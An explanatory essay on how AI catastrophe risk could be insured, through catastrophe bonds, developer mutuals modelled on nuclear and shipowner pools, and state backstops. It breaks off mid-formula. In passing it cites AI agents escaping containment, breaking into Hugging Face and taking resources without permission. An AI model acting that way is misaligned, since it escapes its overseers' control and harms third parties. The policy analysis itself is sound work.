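Trout and colleagues argue that businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, at least 20 times what a specialist policy offers today. They set the demanding condition that insurers, reinsurers, standards bodies and governments build an "AI insurance stack" with eight parts: shared incident data, catastrophe models, technical standards, clear contracts, testing of customers' systems, pricing, monitoring, and claims investigation.

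Testing is probably the most important part. Last year's claims are a poor guide to how this year's models will perform, so an insurer would instead run a customer's agent through realistic tasks and set the premium based on how often it failed. This would give the customer a reason to make the agent more reliable. The tests would work best for ordinary errors, which happen often enough to measure.

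Many of the 37 authors have a stake in this market. Five work for the insurers Generali and QBE, and four, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes one of the technical standards that insurers might adopt. Others work for the brokers Aon and Tysers, for Moody's Analytics, which models risk, and for Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the rest are academics or policy researchers. Only Trout necessarily endorses every claim. The 2030 date is better read as a goal than a forecast.

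Cyber insurance gives some reason for doubt. CSIS says that market took roughly 20 years to mature, and Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. They partly blame insurers for not sharing claims data. They expect AI insurers to gain less from secrecy because AI data loses its value within months. But shared data would become outdated just as quickly, so the case for 2030 depends mostly on whether the tests can predict losses.

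A billion-dollar policy might also exclude the loss that matters most, one that starts with a failure of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses for now. In the table above, this would bring an insurer's position closer to the column for independent losses and make high limits much cheaper. But a business would have no cover if the model failed. It might also have to argue with its insurer over whether the model or the business's settings caused the loss, which is often impossible to establish without good technical records. If the developer were strictly liable to the victims, it and its insurers would have to pay the $10 billion.

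### How catastrophe bonds work

A catastrophe bond lets a company buy cover from investors, who have far more money than insurers do. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and an AI developer could also use one.

1. The developer sets up a separate legal entity and specifies the event, or trigger, that will lead to a payout.
2. Investors buy bonds from the entity, which keeps their money in safe assets.
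3. The developer pays investors a yearly "coupon", which works like an insurance premium.
4. If the trigger occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and investors lose it.
5. If the bond's term ends without a trigger, investors get their money back.

The money behind a catastrophe bond is set aside from the start, so victims don't have to worry that an insurer will go bankrupt. This safety is expensive because a bond needs a dollar for every dollar of cover, whereas an ordinary insurer can support $10 billion of independent policies with $190 million. According to Trout and colleagues, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Bonds are at less of a disadvantage for a loss that hits every customer at once, because an insurer would then need the full $10 billion too.

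*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a guest article published by AI Frontiers in January 2026, proposes bonds for frontier developers. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10% to 14% because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

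Each developer's coupon would depend partly on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent rating of its safety practices. The effect would be small because the coupon would be only $10 million a year. The developer in the running example wouldn't buy the $200 million precaution even if the resulting rating removed the whole coupon.

Larger bonds could give the developer a strong incentive to take the precaution, because investors charge several times the expected loss. If the coupon is six times the expected loss and the yearly chance of an accident is 1%, the developer would pay 6% of its cover each year, and the precaution would reduce that to 3%. On $3.3 billion of cover, the developer would save about $100 million a year. Together with the $100 million it saves in expected damages, this would just cover the cost of the precaution. With fairly priced insurance, the developer would need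 about $20 billion of cover to get the same incentive. The bond's incentive depends on the index detecting the precaution and on investors trusting the index enough to halve the coupon.

### Defining and pricing the trigger

A hurricane bond can use wind speeds or air pressure from public weather stations as its trigger. Most AI catastrophes have no equivalent measurement, and each trigger in the AI Frontiers article has drawbacks.

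The bond could pay when a court awards damages. This ties the payout to actual liability, but victims might wait years for it, and investors couldn't get their money back in the meantime. The payout also depends on someone suing. After the Hugging Face breach, such a bond would have paid the company nothing because it chose not to go to court.

A bond could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission. That would be faster, but the payout might have little to do with the harm. An escape like the one in July could trigger the bond despite causing little damage, while the 300 deaths from the medicine shortage might not trigger it. The evidence would often be in the developer's own records, and a developer facing small claims might prefer not to report the event, although one facing huge claims would have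 a strong reason to.

Another option is to pay when AI losses across the industry exceed a set total. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of careless ones' accidents. Someone would also have to decide which losses AI had caused. The article suggests combining triggers, for example by setting the money aside when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability. That would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

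Investors could most easily define a narrow event that outsiders can observe, such as an outage of more than 12 hours at a named model supplier. The risk modelling company CyberCube has sorted AI events into six categories, including faulty outputs, physical damage and supplier failures, and these might help investors define other events. The events people fear most, such as losing control of an AI system, are probably the hardest to define.

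Pricing is even harder. The 2% expected loss is the article's own estimate, and the article describes the true probability as highly uncertain. With a 12% coupon, a developer would pay 60 times the expected loss if the true figure were 0.2%. If it were 12%, investors would on average earn nothing for taking the risk. An AI catastrophe would probably also lower the price of AI shares, so investors could lose money on the bonds and their shares at the same time. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this would add to their costs.

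The article argues that even a failed bond sale would be useful, since it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they couldn't understand the product. Trout and colleagues note that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and that someone would have to assess the risk, at considerable cost, before a bond could go on sale. Even if investors accepted the trigger and the price, $5 billion in bonds, the article's highest figure, would cover only a twentieth of a $100 billion loss.

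## Pools in which AI developers insure one another

If insurers and bond investors can supply only a few billion dollars of cover, other AI developers are the next possible source. They understand the technology better than most insurers, and some are worth far more than any cover now on sale.

Developers could fund a pool in two ways. In a mutual funded in advance, every member pays a contribution each year and the mutual pays claims out of its savings. Under retrospective assessments, nobody pays until a member has an accident, and then every member owes a share of the damages up to an agreed maximum. Shipowners' mutuals combine the two, collecting yearly contributions and charging members more after a year of high claims.

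A mutual that saves in advance builds up its fund slowly. Suppose five developers each have $20 billion in assets and run a system with a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm. If each wanted $40 billion of cover on top of its own assets, a fair contribution would be $400 million a year, or $2 billion from all five. The mutual would need 20 years to save $40 billion, and there is a 63% chance that at least one developer would have an accident before then. Collecting assessments after an accident leaves the money in the members' businesses until it is needed, but victims then depend on the members still having it.

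### Four rivals who each owe $10 billion

Suppose the five developers choose assessments. After an accident, the developer responsible pays until its $20 billion is gone, and then the other four pay up to $10 billion each. Victims collect $60 billion instead of $20 billion. The $200 million precaution, which halves the chance of the accident, now also benefits the other four developers, who have a say in whether it is taken.

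| Who bears the loss | Share of a $100 billion accident | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The developer responsible | $20 billion | $100 million |
| The four other developers | $40 billion | $200 million |
| Victims | $40 billion | $200 million |

The precaution costs $200 million and saves the five developers $300 million in total, so the group gains by requiring it. The system's owner still wouldn't choose it alone, because it would pay the whole cost and get only a third of the saving. The assessments therefore help only if the other developers can get the owner to act, either by paying part of the cost or by requiring the precaution in the pool's rules.

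Members can agree more easily on a rule that binds all of them than on a payment to one rival, but each would prefer to be exempt from the rule. The next table shows what one developer expects to pay in a year for its own precautions, its own accidents and its share of the other members' accidents.

| | The other four skip the precaution | The other four take it |
|---|---|---|
| This developer skips it | $600 million | $400 million |
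| This developer takes it | $700 million | $500 million |

All five are better off if everyone takes the precaution than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, each developer saves $100 million by skipping it. The pool needs someone to check that members follow the rule, and it needs a penalty of more than $100 million a year for those who don't.

A mutual funded in advance could build that penalty into its prices. If it charged the developer $400 million for the $40 billion of cover without the precaution and $200 million with it, taking the precaution would save the developer $200 million in contributions and $100 million in expected damages. The developer would then take the precaution without pressure from its rivals, provided the mutual could check whether it had.

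### How American nuclear operators share liability

The United States has made its nuclear operators share liability in this way for about 50 years. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover per plant. The act required operators of large reactors to buy the private cover available, added up to $500 million of public money, and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two. In 1975, Congress began replacing the public money with charges on every large reactor, collected after an accident.

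| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The operators of about 95 reactors, including the one responsible | About $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% for legal costs |
| Above the cap of roughly $16 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes to help | – |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, adjusts the assessment for inflation every five years, most recently in 2023. An operator cannot owe more than about $25 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years. In 2024, Congress extended the system until 2065.

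American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that sells the first layer, spreads each policy over its members so that no single company risks $500 million. The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mostly provides first-party cover, paying for damage to the members' own plants and for the electricity they must buy while a reactor is shut. American Nuclear Insurers also runs a pool that reinsures some of the mutual's property cover.

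The nuclear industry's mutual, which supporters of an AI mutual often cite, is a weaker precedent than it appears, because a mutual of AI developers would have to compensate third parties. In the nuclear industry, that compensation comes mainly from the insurers' pool and the assessments.

The act also limits the responsible operator's liability more than the AI pool in the example does. After an accident, the operator owes the same $158 million per reactor as everyone else and keeps the rest of its assets. If the AI pool copied this rule, with each developer owing $10 billion, the precaution would save the developer that took it only $50 million a year instead of $100 million. Even the cheaper $50 million precaution, staff who watch the riskiest tests around the clock, would save only as much as it costs.

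Nuclear operators have another reason to be careful, because a serious accident also destroys a reactor worth billions of dollars. An AI developer whose agents shut down a power grid might lose customers or its freedom to operate, but it would still have its model and its computers. An AI pool would therefore be wise to pay claims from the responsible developer's own money before using other members' money.

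### What Three Mile Island cost and changed

The only serious test of the American system came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a relatively minor cooling fault led to the meltdown, and investigators blamed badly designed instruments and alarms as well as poor emergency training.

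Insurers paid living expenses for families who had evacuated, reimbursed lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million in the first layer. The other operators therefore paid no assessments, and they have paid none since, so nobody knows how readily they would pay a large one.

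The Three Mile Island accident also showed that strict liability may not apply even to a serious accident, depending on what triggers it. Operators lose most of their legal defences only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the Commission decided that the accident, the worst in the history of American nuclear power, did not qualify.

The damage to the plant cost far more than the harm to outsiders. Cleaning up the reactor took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, more than three times the owner's property insurance. Operators founded the mutual in 1980 in response to the accident, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*.

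They had already set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It sends experts from one operator to inspect another's plants, and collects and shares what they learn. Trout notes that members of the mutual have to belong to the institute, so an operator that ignored it would put its insurance at risk. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

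The institute has a good reputation. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits it with making plants safer and more profitable. Trout, who has no such connection, reports that other commentators also find the institute very effective. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from peer review.

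It is also unclear how much the assessments contributed. The commentator aashishreddy argues in a post that operators created the institute partly because another operator's negligence could cost them money. In 1979, however, the most they could owe was $5 million per reactor, a small sum for a utility. They had much more to fear from the public and the government. Live Science reports that support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, and a second accident might have closed every plant in the country. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that competitors will police one another when one firm's accident threatens them all, but it provides little evidence about whether a legal duty to share the damages would be enough by itself.

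### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say its liability cap subsidises nuclear power, because operators pay nothing for harm above $16 billion. Such harm is possible. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, although this includes dismantling the damaged plant. Defenders reply that the Treasury has never paid a claim for a commercial reactor under the act, and that few other industries must pay for their competitors' accidents.

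The Treasury's record doesn't settle the matter, because a free guarantee has value even if it is never used. A borrower benefits from having a rich guarantor, for example, even if the guarantor never has to pay. Here the guarantee comes mainly from potential victims, who lose the right to sue for more than the cap. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1978, partly because victims gain a more certain source of payment in return.

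Economists' estimates of the subsidy range from about $600,000 per reactor a year, the Congressional Budget Office's figure in 2008, to more than $20 million. The range is wide because the value depends on how likely very large accidents are. For an accident that would do $100 billion of harm above the cap, the subsidy is worth $10 million a year at an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 and $100,000 at 1 in a million. No reactor fleet has run long enough for anyone to distinguish between those probabilities.

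A liability cap subsidises an operator only to the extent that the operator could have paid more without it. It gives a great deal of protection to a utility with $16 billion of its own and very little to one with $500 million. Price-Anderson probably subsidises the larger operators, but it also makes the whole industry pay for some harm that would have bankrupted the smaller ones.

### Shipowners' clubs as a model for AI

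Shipowners have more experience of sharing liability to outsiders. In the 1850s, British law exposed them to large new claims for injuries and damage that insurers were unwilling to cover, so shipowners founded the first mutual "protection" club in 1855. Twelve such clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026).

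The clubs layer their coverage much like the AI schemes in earlier examples. Each club pays its own members' claims up to $10 million, and all 12 share the cost of larger ones. They also buy reinsurance together for claims of up to $3.1 billion. For claims beyond that, the clubs can call on their members for more money, up to a total of about $9 billion. A club can raise a member's contribution or refuse to cover a ship that fails its safety standards.

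Afroze proposes AI pools on this model for finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies that sell or use AI systems would have to join once they passed a certain size, such as 10,000 automated hiring decisions a year. Contributions would depend on how many people a member's systems affect and on its safety practices, such as human oversight. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, the three together would pay up to $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would recover the money from any member that had broken its rules.

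These pools could work well for a hospital whose AI agent misreads scans. They would help much less with a $100 billion accident, because the members' own layers of cover end at $500 million and reinsurers are reluctant to take on large AI losses. Sharing claims between industries also helps little if a bank, a hospital and a recruiter all use the same model.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also suggests an industry pool. Frontier developers would buy compulsory private insurance, the pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the worst losses. Insurers already find recurring losses the easiest to price, so the pool would mostly be useful for its shared record of what goes wrong.

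### Shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would use the pool for catastrophes instead. If a frontier developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman takes the idea from US state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the policyholders of a failed competitor. The four rivals in the running example owe their $10 billion under a limited version of this rule.

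The other developers would normally pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money. Friedman calls this an exhaustion threshold and compares it to the deductible on an insurance policy. The threshold matters most for accidents that the developer could partly pay for. Suppose an accident would do $45 billion of harm and again has a 1% chance of happening each year, which a precaution would halve. If the developer has to lose its whole $20 billion before the others pay, the precaution saves it $100 million a year. If the others start paying after the first $5 billion, the precaution saves it only $25 million.

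Friedman would still consider an earlier trigger in some cases, because a bankrupt developer might be close to a safety breakthrough or might sell its technology to someone less scrupulous. The rivals' money could then be a loan, which would restore some of the incentive. However, almost any failing developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough, and the claim would be hard to check.

Each firm's share of a rival's bill would depend on how risky the firm was. This would work well if the formula could account for the $200 million precaution. Suppose one firm had an accident and its four rivals would normally split the $40 billion bill equally. If the developer was one of those four and had halved its own risk by taking the precaution, its share would fall from $10 billion to about $5.7 billion. Across the accidents of all four of its competitors, such reductions would be worth about $170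 million a year. Together with the $100 million the developer saves in its own expected damages, that is more than the precaution costs, so the developer would gain by taking it whether or not its rivals had.

Friedman suggests a formula that would base each firm's share on its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures are easy to check, but they measure a developer's size and hardly reflect how careful it is. A developer could reduce its share by shrinking but not by containing its agents better. The formula would also need inspections, which someone would have to carry out.

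Friedman expects AI developers to decide among themselves how to cooperate. They might agree on common safety practices and audits, share tools for controlling AI systems, or set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete for clients. The plan leaves the choice to developers because they know more about the technology than a regulator does. The plan depends on courts holding developers liable.

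### A mutual for frontier developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and fund safety research for all of them. The article argues that liability law will not suffice because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without any expert finding out what went wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a mutual that would have to pay for the next escape would have had a reason to find out which warnings OpenAI had missed.

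The best argument for a mutual is probably that it can fund shared research. A developer that spends $200 million on a better way to contain agents bears the whole cost, while its competitors can often copy the result. If the method halved the risk for all five developers in the example, it would prevent $2.5 billion a year in expected harm. A mutual could fund the work by charging each developer $40 million, whereas competing insurers have little reason to pay for it.

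Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Dattani and Kvist founded and which would be well placed to sell its services to such a mutual. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites an older precedent, the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged its members to build in brick.

A frontier developer's risk is harder to price than a house's risk of fire. Anyone could see whether a house was made of brick, and fires were common enough for people in Philadelphia to learn that brick houses were safer. The mutual might therefore begin by requiring obvious precautions and charging members much the same price until it had learned more about their risks.

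### Would rivals police one another?

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* argues for shared liability on the grounds that developers who would have to pay for a competitor's catastrophe will monitor that competitor. They do have an incentive to monitor, but each would prefer that someone else do it. In the running example, each rival saves $50 million a year if another developer takes the precaution. If inspecting that developer costs $60 million, no rival will do it alone, though four rivals could share an inspector for $15 million each. This is a good reason to have a mutual with its own staff and compulsory fees rather than rely on assessments alone.

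The inspectors also need access to trade secrets. In 1979, most American utilities had a local monopoly, so an engineer who visited another company's plant could do little to steal its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. The Los Angeles Times piece doubts that they would lend one another their key employees, and suggests that a review body hire its own engineers at good salaries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for "embedded evaluators" who would work inside the companies. A mutual could use such people to set its prices, and could tell members the prices without revealing the secrets.

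Shared liability also gives developers a reason to hide one another's mistakes. Suppose an engineer at one developer learns why another developer's agents escaped. If the victims can prove that those agents did the damage, the engineer's employer owes $10 billion, so it would prefer that the engineer stay silent. Victims need that evidence even under strict liability, so a law that created such a pool should require members to report serious incidents to a public authority as well as to each other.

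Companies that meet to discuss safety could also use a common standard to delay new products or keep prices high, and justify this as caution. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a challenge under American antitrust law, but would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Afroze also wants antitrust immunity for the pools. An exemption should cover safety rules, inspections and contributions, but leave agreements on prices illegal. An agreement to delay a release is harder to classify, because it could protect the public, the companies' profits or both.

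Newcomers pose a similar problem. A start-up worth $1 billion might run a system as dangerous as anyone else's. If it joined the five developers in the example, and each of them still owed up to $10 billion, its accidents would cost each of them an expected $100 million a year. In return, it could contribute at most $1 billion towards any of their accidents. The established developers would have a sound financial reason to demand costly precautions from it or keep it out, and they would also benefit from having one fewer competitor. If the law required developers to join the pool before running a frontier model, excluding the start-up would effectively ban it from running one. It would therefore need a right of appeal to someone outside the pool, such as the insurance regulators who would approve contributions under Afroze's plan.

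The richest members might object even more strongly. At OpenAI's recent valuation, its shareholders already have enough at stake to want the $200 million precaution for its own system, so shared liability would mainly add a duty to pay on behalf of poorer competitors. That might be fair if the whole industry profits from the public's tolerance of AI, but a company in that position would probably lobby against the law or insist on a low maximum.

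With five members instead of the operators of 95 reactors, it would be easier to notice who was neglecting safety. Each member would also have more at stake in the others' safety, because each rival in the AI example pays a quarter of the shared layer, while the owner of a single reactor pays only about 1% of the nuclear pool's second layer. But a small group can also agree more easily to keep standards low, and if one member cannot pay its assessment, a quarter of the money is missing.

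The members may well run out of money at the same time. An AI catastrophe at one company could lead governments to restrict all of them and drive away their customers, just as Three Mile Island damaged every nuclear utility. If the four rivals were each worth $20 billion before the accident and $5 billion a week later, they could pay at most half of the $40 billion they owed. The pool could require members to keep the money in government bonds, but this would tie up capital in advance. Collecting a little each year, as the nuclear industry's pool does, would bankrupt fewer members, but a $10 billion assessment paid at $500 million a year would take 20 years to reach the victims in full.

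Nuclear operators also had a regulator that could shut their plants. Trout names that threat as one of the features that made self-regulation work, along with peer pressure and the industry's dependence on public trust. The Los Angeles Times piece argues that AI lacks such a threat because the American government no longer seems able to intervene credibly. Even so, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. Such cooperation is easiest while all the leading companies want it. A pool would have to keep a member that disliked an inspector's findings and wanted to leave, and it could do so only if the law required every developer running frontier models to belong.

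## Public money behind the private layers

An insurance pool of AI developers might run out of money when victims need it, because one catastrophe could ruin all its members. A national government can borrow against decades of future taxes, so most plans for very large AI accidents have the state pay once private coverage runs out. The plans differ on what the state should charge for this backing, and the charge largely determines whether public money makes developers more or less careful.

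### Four roles for the state

If private payers cover the first $60 billion of the $100 billion accident in the running example, the state pays the last $40 billion. With a 1% chance of the accident each year, the state would lose an average of $400 million a year.

| Role of the state | Before an accident | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Reinsurer for a fee | Collects about $400 million a year | Pays $40 billion |
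| Free backstop | Collects nothing | Pays $40 billion |
| Lender | Collects nothing | Advances $40 billion and recovers it later |
| Sole insurer | Collects fees for all the cover, because no private insurer takes part | Pays whatever the developer can't |

Victims receive $100 billion in all four cases, but different people bear the cost. Under a free backstop, taxpayers bear it. Under a loan, the state would have to collect repayment from the surviving developers, because the developer responsible has already lost its $20 billion and can't repay. Careful companies would therefore pay for an accident that a careless company caused.

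### Terrorism reinsurance in the United States and Britain

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American businesses could no longer buy the terrorism cover that their bank loans required. Trout and colleagues report that airlines grounded planes and developers halted large construction projects. They put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, with only $56 billion of it from lost lives and property. They fear that insurers would also stop offering cover after an AI catastrophe, and argue that governments should agree on a backstop beforehand. The comparison has a weakness, because most buildings were as safe after the attacks as before, whereas an AI catastrophe might be a good reason to use less AI.

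Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their business customers, and they pay nothing in advance for federal reinsurance. After an attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, each insurer first pays claims up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance the act covers. The Treasury then pays 80% of the rest if industry-wide losses exceed $200 million. Payments stop once losses reach $100 billion in a year.

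For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums that faces $5 billion of claims pays the first $200 million. The Treasury pays 80% of the remaining $4.8 billion, or $3.84 billion, and the insurer pays the other $960 million.

The Treasury must recover much or all of what it spends through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums if the industry's total losses stay below a threshold set by law (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Federal support therefore works like a loan after moderate attacks, but the Treasury doesn't have to recover its spending after enormous ones.

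No insurer has ever made a claim on the federal terrorism insurance programme, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The current law expires at the end of 2027. In June, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034 and to raise the smallest loss that can count as terrorism from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two chambers still had to settle their differences over thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

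Britain charges for its support of terrorism insurance. After IRA bombs in the City of London in the early 1990s, insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism cover for commercial property. Insurers pay premiums to Pool Re, which pays the Treasury for an unlimited guarantee. If an attack exhausted Pool Re's savings, the Treasury would lend it the money to pay claims, and Pool Re would repay it from later premiums. Pool Re has paid for several attacks, including the Manchester bombing of 1996, without using the guarantee.

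Pool Re is the better model for AI because it builds up private money before the state has to pay. But neither scheme was designed for customers who create the risk. A landlord can add barriers and guards but has little influence over whether terrorists attack, so cheap cover has a limited effect on safety, whereas an AI developer's decisions strongly affect whether its agents escape. Trout and colleagues call the American programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. If free reinsurance makes even the targets of terrorism less careful, it would probably do more harm among AI developers.

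A legislature couldn't simply add AI to the American programme either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not terrorists, so the Treasury would have had no act of terrorism to certify. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, raised a similar problem about cyberattacks in a comment to the Treasury. It added that the programme restored cover that insurers had stopped selling, whereas cyber insurers still sell policies and mainly fear one event that hits many customers. AI insurance has both problems, since insurers sell small policies but not cover for catastrophes.

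### Why contributions must follow risk

The case for risk-priced contributions to a public-private fund rests on four premises.

1. A developer takes a precaution only if the precaution saves it more money than it costs.
2. The saving can come from two places: the developer expects to lose less of its own money, or it pays less to those who cover the rest.
3. A developer can't lose more than its assets, so above that amount only a lower contribution can save it money.
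4. A contribution falls when a developer takes a precaution only if whoever sets the contribution can detect the precaution and charges less for it.

A public layer therefore gives a developer more reason to be careful only if the developer's contribution rises and falls with its own risk. Averaging contributions across the industry doesn't work, because if five developers share the cost equally and one halves its risk, it receives only a fifth of the saving.

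The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because some founders care about safety for its own sake and others are so confident that they ignore a fee they consider mistaken. But a fund that relied on good intentions would not need to charge for risk. The fourth premise causes more trouble in practice, because the state needs information about a laboratory that the laboratory itself may not have.

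Under this argument, the state could also set a condition instead of a price, by refusing cover to any developer that has not taken the $200 million precaution. If the law required developers to have cover, this condition would have the same effect as a safety rule, with the limits that Shavell saw in such rules.

### The full $100 billion

In the running example, three payers now cover the whole accident. The developer loses its own $20 billion first, a mutual of developers pays the next $40 billion, and the state pays the last $40 billion. The mutual and the state can both see whether the developer has taken the $200 million precaution, and they charge a fair price.

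| Yearly cost to the developer | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The precaution itself | – | $200 million |
| Its own money, first $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| Contribution to the mutual, next $40 billion | $400 million | $200 million |
| Fee to the state, last $40 billion | $400 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$1 billion** | **$700 million** |

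These totals match the cost to society in Shavell's model, with and without the precaution, so the developer's interest and the public's are the same again. The example ignores the small effect of fees on the developer's own assets. The next table shows what happens when some of the charges no longer depend on risk. Its last column gives the most the developer would spend on any precaution that halves the chance of the accident, whereas society would want it to spend up to $500 million.

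| Arrangement | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Most it would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual and state both follow risk | $1 billion | $700 million | $500 million |
| Mutual follows risk, state charges a flat $400 million | $1 billion | $900 million | $300 million |
| Mutual follows risk, state charges nothing | $600 million | $500 million | $300 million |
| Mutual and state both charge a flat $400 million | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $100 million |

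A flat public fee doesn't stop the developer from taking the $200 million precaution, because the layers below it already save the developer $300 million. It would stop the developer from taking one that cost $400 million, although that would also be worth buying. In the notation used earlier, with M for the mutual's layer and F for the flat fee, the developer minimises

x + p(x) · (A + M) + F

and F has no effect on its choice of x. Since A and M add up to 60% of the harm, the developer stops spending when another dollar would still prevent about $1.67 of expected harm. That is much better than the five dollars it would leave on the table without any fund, but the improvement comes from the mutual.

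A free public layer and a flat fee also distort the developer's decision to run a system, in opposite directions. With the precaution, the system costs society $700 million a year. If the public layer is free, the developer pays only $500 million of that, so it would run the system even if it earned $600 million, less than its cost to society. With a flat fee of $400 million, the developer pays $900 million in total and would shut down a system that earned $800 million, even though those earnings exceed the cost to society.

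### Charging a tax instead

Economists have a simpler tool for harm to outsiders, a tax equal to the expected harm, called a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who proposed it in 1920. In the running example, the developer already stands to lose its own $20 billion, so the tax should cover only the expected harm above that amount. That comes to $800 million a year without the precaution and $400 million with it. The developer would again face total costs of $1 billion and $700 million.

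The tax therefore produces the same care as the fully priced fund, even though it provides no insurance. But victims get paid only if the government also promises to pay them. The fee for the public layer is in effect a tax combined with that promise.

Liability insurance pays victims nothing when their claims fail, but a tax could still charge for all the expected harm, whatever a court might decide later. A tax is therefore a better answer than liability insurance to Kovac's worry that courts would excuse developers for harm nobody foresaw, though officials would still have to estimate that harm.

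Insurance has a different advantage, which is that a mutual has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, because it loses its members' money if it guesses too low. A finance ministry that sets a tax too low may not notice for decades, and the mistake costs it nothing if it hasn't promised to compensate victims.

### Trout's programme for uninsurable risks

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the American government insure developers directly, for a fee that would be both a tax and a premium. Trout chose this over reinsurance because a reinsurance programme would charge private insurers rather than the developers whose behaviour the fee is meant to change.

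The programme would run roughly as follows:

1. A developer must join before it trains a model above a set amount of computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
2. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do.
3. Every year, experts estimate how likely each disaster is. They include the developers, but most are independent.
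4. The agency multiplies likelihood by harm to set a fee for each training run, and keeps the scale fixed until the next survey.
5. A developer that skipped the last survey may not train a new frontier model until it has taken part in one.

Trout argues that developers could use the survey to reveal how dangerous they think their models are without disclosing the secrets behind that opinion. The survey should also cost less than hiring many inspectors.

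Trout wants fees to follow risk because the government's earlier fees for covering nuclear plants did so only crudely. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could cut its fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout's own design risks the same fault, because he recommends that the fee depend on computing power, and his sample survey question is how likely a disaster is "for an AI trained on compute x". A developer that spent $200 million on containment would use as much computing power as before, so its fee might not fall. Trout also mentions individualised fees, which the programme needs. To set them, experts would have to be asked about each developer by name and given enough information to tell one from another.

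Some of the money would go back into safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions using quadratic financing. This formula sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, but it rewards companies for splitting one contribution into several or trading favours. Trout proposes policing both practices.

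### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Experts have little reason to think hard about a survey, and developers have an incentive to lie, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that MIT researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

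For each possible answer k, let x̄ₖ be the share of respondents who choose it, and let ȳₖ be the average share that respondents predicted for it (a geometric mean). Someone who chooses answer k and predicts a share of yⱼ for each answer j scores

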